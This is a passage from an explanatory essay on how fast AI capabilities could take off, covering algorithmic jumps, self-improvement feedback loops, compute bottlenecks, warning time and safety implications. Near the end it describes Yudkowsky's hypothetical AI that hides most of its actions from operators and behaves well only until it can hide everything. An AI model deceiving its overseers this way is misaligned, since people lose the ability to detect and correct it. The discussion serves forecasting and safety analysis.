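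Another reader answers that engineers need not find the parts in the order evolution did. The steam engine developed through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The reader also suggests that rat brains may already use all the important ideas, in which case going from a rat-like AI to a human-like one might require little more than extra hardware. Both are possible, but researchers who can test and change a partial design are less likely to end up with parts that do nothing.

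Demski, who in 2025 put the chance of AI rapidly improving itself by 2029 at about 50 percent, responds differently to the view that many ideas are missing. Another participant had compared fixing the weaknesses of language models to whack-a-mole, a game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Demski replies that AI developers can miss as often as they like and try again. That answers the worry that they will never finish, but gradual progress also consists of a long series of fixes.

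### Do people learn from so little data because of a better algorithm?

A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of this difference comes from children's sensory data and the size of the brain, though people often take it as a sign that the brain has a far better algorithm. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and larger networks generally need less data. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest current models.

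People also bring knowledge to each new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues gave players a simple video game that they normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise them, players took more than 20 minutes. The essay similarly argues that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is building on nearly two decades of experience.

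Byrnes replies that sight provides more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people blind from birth are as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require sight. He also says this was never his main reason for expecting low computing requirements.

The essay's author expects that AI will need more computation to learn from less data. A system might replay its experiences many times or practise in an imagined version of the world. The author concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least a thousand times as much computing power as the best gaming card offers. That would greatly affect who could build one, but it matters less to whether there is a jump, because a large AI company could easily supply a thousand times the power of one card.

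### Overtaking a heavily optimised rival

The argument from limiting factors does not apply to an algorithm that nobody has worked on. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that fitting a crude first program to the hardware could alone make the program perhaps 20 times as efficient. A new method can therefore improve tenfold soon after its discovery.

It still has to overtake language models, which thousands of people have been improving for years. Suppose the best language model has reached level $B$ on some metric, and each version of the new method is $r$ times as good as the one before. If $N_k$ is the last version that does not beat the language model, and $N_{k+1}$ the first that does, then

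$$\frac{N_{k+1}}{B} = \frac{r N_k}{B} \leq r$$

because $N_k$ is no greater than $B$. If language models are at 100 and the new method starts at 1 and triples each time, its versions score 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243. The new method has improved 243-fold, but the best AI in the world has improved only 2.4-fold at the moment of overtaking. For that moment to bring a tenfold jump, at least one step in the new method's own development must be tenfold or more.

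Whether steps can be that large at that stage depends on how much unused computing power is available. Greenblatt estimates from an AlphaGo program that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If the new method first matches skilled people on ten chips, a company could use 3,000 chips for the next training run and reach the strongly superhuman level in one step. If it first matches them on the world's largest cluster, nobody can add that much hardware quickly. With training computation growing fourfold to sixfold a year, the same improvement would take about two to four years unless the method also became more efficient.

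The gap could also be much wider than in Go. Human ability follows a bell curve, and Greenblatt's two levels are 5.5 standard deviations apart. Once AI matches top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, closing the gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, which would slow even a team that started with ten chips.

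The disagreement is largely about where the first competent version appears. Greenblatt expects companies to use their big clusters to make an inefficient version work. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. Laboratories usually test ideas on a small scale first, which slightly favours Byrnes if the algorithm works well on a few chips. If it works only on a huge scale, probably only a large company could find it.

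The number of improvements left to make after the discovery also matters. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency quickly, unless somebody finds a different approach. As evidence, he estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core algorithms of language models have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. This fits small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which accounted for less than a factor of ten of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

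Christiano usually argues for gradual progress, but a claim he made in 2018 supports Byrnes here. He thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and all the technology of 2017 except AI, could plausibly come close to that year's best AI results in three years. That is 60 person-years, not far from the top of Byrnes's range. But a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay listed more than a dozen recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and thought one of them alone was worth a factor of two. Gundlach's team replied that these fell outside the period they were studying. Improvements of that size add up, and a new method might need just as many of them.

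As language models improve, a new method must be more advanced before anyone prefers it, so less research may separate that point from superintelligence. But the new method would also replace something much more capable, so the jump in capability at that point would be smaller.

### What early evidence would distinguish the two views

Byrnes's view is hard to test in advance because it predicts that the most important method will look unimportant until late. His claim about the limits of language models is easier to check, because it is wrong if they begin to found and run large companies without human help. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results weaken the older complaint that language models fail whenever a problem is unfamiliar, but they don't show whether the models can manage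 a long project alone, because a proof has a clear goal and a reliable test of success.

Byrnes and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also disagree about something an experiment could test. Byrnes says no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The essay gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method, with a few ordinary additions, could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. Success would suggest that AI needs scale more than a new algorithm, though failure would not prove that the missing algorithm is simple.

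If a brain-like method begins to show promise, steady gains from adding it to language models would support Greenblatt, as would a first success that needed a giant cluster and years of further improvements. A system that learned unfamiliar jobs on a few chips, and improved greatly whenever its developers added more chips, would support Byrnes. Forecasters who follow only the best language models would miss that evidence, so they would also need to test obscure methods with different amounts of computation and see how fast each one improves.

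## What the answer implies for the speed of AI takeoff

How much a sudden discovery would shorten AI takeoff depends on how fast AI was already improving. Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so a discovery that multiplies it by $J$ overnight brings progress forward by

$$\text{months gained} = 12 \times \frac{\ln J}{\ln 15}$$

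For a tenfold discovery, this comes to about ten months.

Estimates of both growth rates vary widely, so the table uses several. It also shows how large a jump would have to be to equal ten years of progress, the minimum that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time gained by a tenfold jump | Jump equal to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
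| 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 15 months | 60 million-fold |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 10 months | 580 billion-fold |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 8 months | 590 trillion-fold |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 7 months | 98,000 trillion-fold |

The Epoch Capabilities Index leads to a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index score. The index has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so the jump would equal roughly 13 months of progress.

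A tenfold jump saves more time when other progress is slow. If a chip shortage stopped training computation from growing, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the jump would equal about 25 months of progress. If AI were already progressing ten times as fast as it is now, the jump would equal only one month of progress.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Even if no discovery brings a large jump, takeoff could be quick. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, begins by estimating how much more effective compute AI would need to go from readily doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. If, for illustration, it needed 10,000 times as much, developers would get there in 3.4 years at 15-fold growth a year.

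A tenfold discovery would shorten that to a little over two and a half years. But if AI made algorithmic research three times as fast, so that efficiency rose 27-fold a year instead of threefold, the same progress would take 1.9 years. In this example, a steady speed-up saves more time than the discovery.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He predicts that it will. Even this slow takeoff would be extremely fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained.

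Smooth growth can fail this test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagines that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output. In its example, AI output triples every year. The table extends the example to other growth rates, with human output held constant:

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Growth in world output over the previous four years |
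|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When AI output triples each year, the world economy almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would be enough to pass Christiano's test. When AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy falls far short of passing. AI output still grows by the same factor every year, without a jump, but for most of that time it is too small to affect the total.

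The test also measures how quickly people put AI to use. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that regulation would delay this. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that did it in an hour would not get vaccines to patients much sooner. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Whether or not he is right, slow economic growth is weak evidence that AI is improving slowly.

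### How AI could speed up its own development

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to help build better AI. Christiano argues that systems mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. By the time an AI can decide to design better chips for itself, for example, companies will already have used weaker AI to improve their chips. The feedback loop would therefore start out weak, and people could watch it strengthen.

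Yudkowsky's argument concerns returns on cognitive reinvestment, his term for how much more capable a mind becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. The brains of human ancestors kept improving even though they played no part in their own redesign. An AI could take part by studying its own code, copying itself and testing changes on the copies, so each improvement could help produce the next.

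This is a good reason to think the loop could become strong, but it doesn't show how long it would stay weak first. A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ measures how strongly past improvements affect the pace of new ones. Under this equation, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

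| Value of $r$ | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 3 years and 4 months |

All three cases start at the same pace, and none contains a jump. When $r$ is 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 41 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but it could be very fast before then.

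Cunningham and colleagues break $r$ into two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Discoveries can make later ones easier, but researchers usually find the easiest ideas first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this part is well below 1. The second part is the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more research. If the two parts add up to more than 1, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating even with no additional researchers or chips. If the sum is below 1, AI can still speed up research, but it cannot keep progress accelerating by itself.

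### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI could supply a huge number of researchers, but they would need computers for their experiments. If a shortage of computers limited how much they could learn, extra researchers would make little difference, just as speeding up one part of a program does little when another part takes most of the time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with computation, it should respond by using much more computation per employee.

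For each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computation, the companies used about 2.6 percent more computation per employee. This suggests that computation and employees can replace each other fairly easily. A company with few chips but many AI researchers could have them choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

However, the models that companies want to improve also grew much larger over this period, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate fell from 2.6 to −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments must grow together, so adding a million AI researchers without more experiments would achieve nothing.

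In that case, algorithmic progress could explode only if it made further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The evidence is too thin to choose between these answers. It consists of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computation was always a third of training computation. They took that ratio from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

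A shortage of chips could also limit how much developers gain from new algorithms. Some algorithms, including the transformer, save more computation in larger training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough training computation. Automated researchers might then invent excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. But developers may have found so many methods that help more in larger runs because they expected computation to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they have.

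### The time each round takes

Each round of self-improvement also takes time. After an AI designs a better training method, developers have to train a new model with it before that model can contribute to research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and argues that most models of the feedback loop neglect it.

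He discusses an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite.

If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year, but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that, when improvement comes in separate rounds, growth can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvement in each round.

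An AI can already rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects this kind of improvement to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. He thinks it plausible that AI will improve steadily at human speed, then accelerate as it shortens each round of improvement, then improve steadily at a much higher speed until progress levels off.

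A minimum generation time is therefore a strong argument against infinite growth, but it gives little reason to expect a manageable takeoff. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Why acceleration might not last

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid acceleration could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

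One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies greatly increased their spending. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as humans, because it comes from the problems themselves.

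He also expects physical limits and slow steps, such as building factories, to hold back progress. And he argues that large increases in computing power bring much smaller increases in performance. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computation has produced roughly linear growth in ratings.

Past trends give another reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population had been growing faster than exponentially. If it had continued on their curve, it would have become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed, and there are now a little over 8 billion people.

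These objections are strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a short burst. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder modest advances beyond current knowledge, and the equation for $r$ already allows for diminishing returns. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems become harder, which has to be measured.

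He accepts that one or several sharp leaps could in theory quickly produce superintelligence, but thinks this possibility needs more argument before it adds much to the case for an explosion.

A burst could end because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Progress would then slow unless AI became good at harder tasks, such as designing new kinds of model. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

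AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful for other work. Progress in software and mathematics might speed up while jobs with no clear test of success change slowly.

### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much AI's capability rises when algorithms improve. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

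They estimate that algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the first quantity is $\ln 3/\ln 3$, or 1. For the last, they estimate that each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The loop therefore becomes self-sustaining if one extra point increases research effort by at least

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

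or 15 percent.

To see whether AI has reached that level, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI did not clearly raise productivity at the start of this period. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. On these figures, the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

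The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. Speeding up individual tasks also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, since research needs computation too.

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent. The engineers' estimate would then be high enough for a self-sustaining loop. But research effort has probably been growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

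The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold than that it was safely below it. It also averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, largely because researchers were using AI. A loop could speed up progress that much without yet sustaining its own acceleration.

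### One discovery and the feedback loop

A discovery can affect takeoff by raising effective compute at once, as a more efficient training method would. It can also strengthen the feedback loop, which may matter more. For example, a new method might let AI do a part of research that only people could do before.

One estimate is that each index point adds 9 percent to research effort. If that rate stayed the same after a tenfold gain in efficiency, the gain would make AI more capable but would not push the loop past the threshold in the model used by Cunningham and colleagues. AI development would be about ten months ahead, but it would not keep accelerating on its own.

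Now suppose AI can write and run experiments but cannot judge which are worth running, and someone discovers how to train that judgement. The new system scores only slightly higher on general tests, but each further improvement in AI now adds 18 percent to research effort instead of 9. That is above the 15 percent threshold, so progress becomes self-reinforcing.

The difference would be hard to see at first. Suppose such a discovery raises $r$ in the equation for algorithmic efficiency from 0.8 to 1.2 but leaves the initial pace unchanged, so that the next doubling takes a year either way. The tenth doubling would then take about three and a half years without the discovery and three and a half months with it.

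A discovery that takes AI past a threshold is the most plausible way for one advance to cause a fast takeoff without making AI ten times as capable at one stroke. Like the last layer of Fermi's reactor, the discovery could look much like the ones before it. Ordinary improvements could also take AI past the threshold, so people might later disagree about whether the final discovery was special.

If the loop let AI researchers try many more ideas, they might also find an important one sooner, perhaps the kind of learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. A gradual acceleration could then lead to a jump in capability.

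### Warning time and the lead over rivals

Governments would lose most of a year of preparation in a tenfold jump. An agency that assessed AI once a year could miss the whole change. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring AI often enough to detect sudden jumps, and say that the share of AI research done by AI is the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

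A feedback loop should give more warning than an isolated discovery, because AI will probably do part of the research before it does nearly all of it. But most of the evidence will be inside companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. He also warns that we cannot determine whether an explosion will follow by measuring the loop's current strength, because that strength may change as AI improves.

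A feedback loop could also give one company a much larger lead than a single discovery would. A tenfold discovery puts its owner about ten months ahead, but only until others copy it. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted three and a half months. In a feedback loop, because progress accelerates, a company's lead in capability can keep growing even if its rival stays the same number of months behind.

Suppose a rival is always three months behind. At present growth rates, the leader has about twice as much effective compute as the rival, which corresponds to roughly four points on the Epoch index. If both companies were progressing ten times as fast, the same three months would give the leader almost 900 times as much, or about 44 points if the current relationship between compute and score still held. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues warn that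 a country or company could gain a great deal of power over others in this way, even with a small initial technical lead.

### Learning from weaker systems

Gradual progress would let safety researchers learn from weaker systems first. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it could be worth reaching AGI sooner if that made takeoff slower.

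That trade makes sense only if developers and governments use the extra time well. A slow takeoff also has its own dangers. Several very powerful AI systems might exist at once, and the safe ones would have to compete with unsafe ones that people had already released.

Lessons from weaker systems may also fail to carry over to stronger ones, even when progress is smooth. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. If it has harmful goals, it still has good reason to behave well, because the operators would probably catch it misbehaving. That reason disappears once its abilities grow slightly and it can hide everything. The operators could have learned almost nothing from its earlier good behaviour about what it would do next.

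If AGI instead comes from a new algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, researchers would have little time to find out whether safety methods that work on language models also work on the new system. Those methods might depend on how language models learn.

In a fast feedback loop, the weaker systems would exist, but researchers might not have time to learn from them. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month safety study would describe a model as outdated as a five-year-old model is today.
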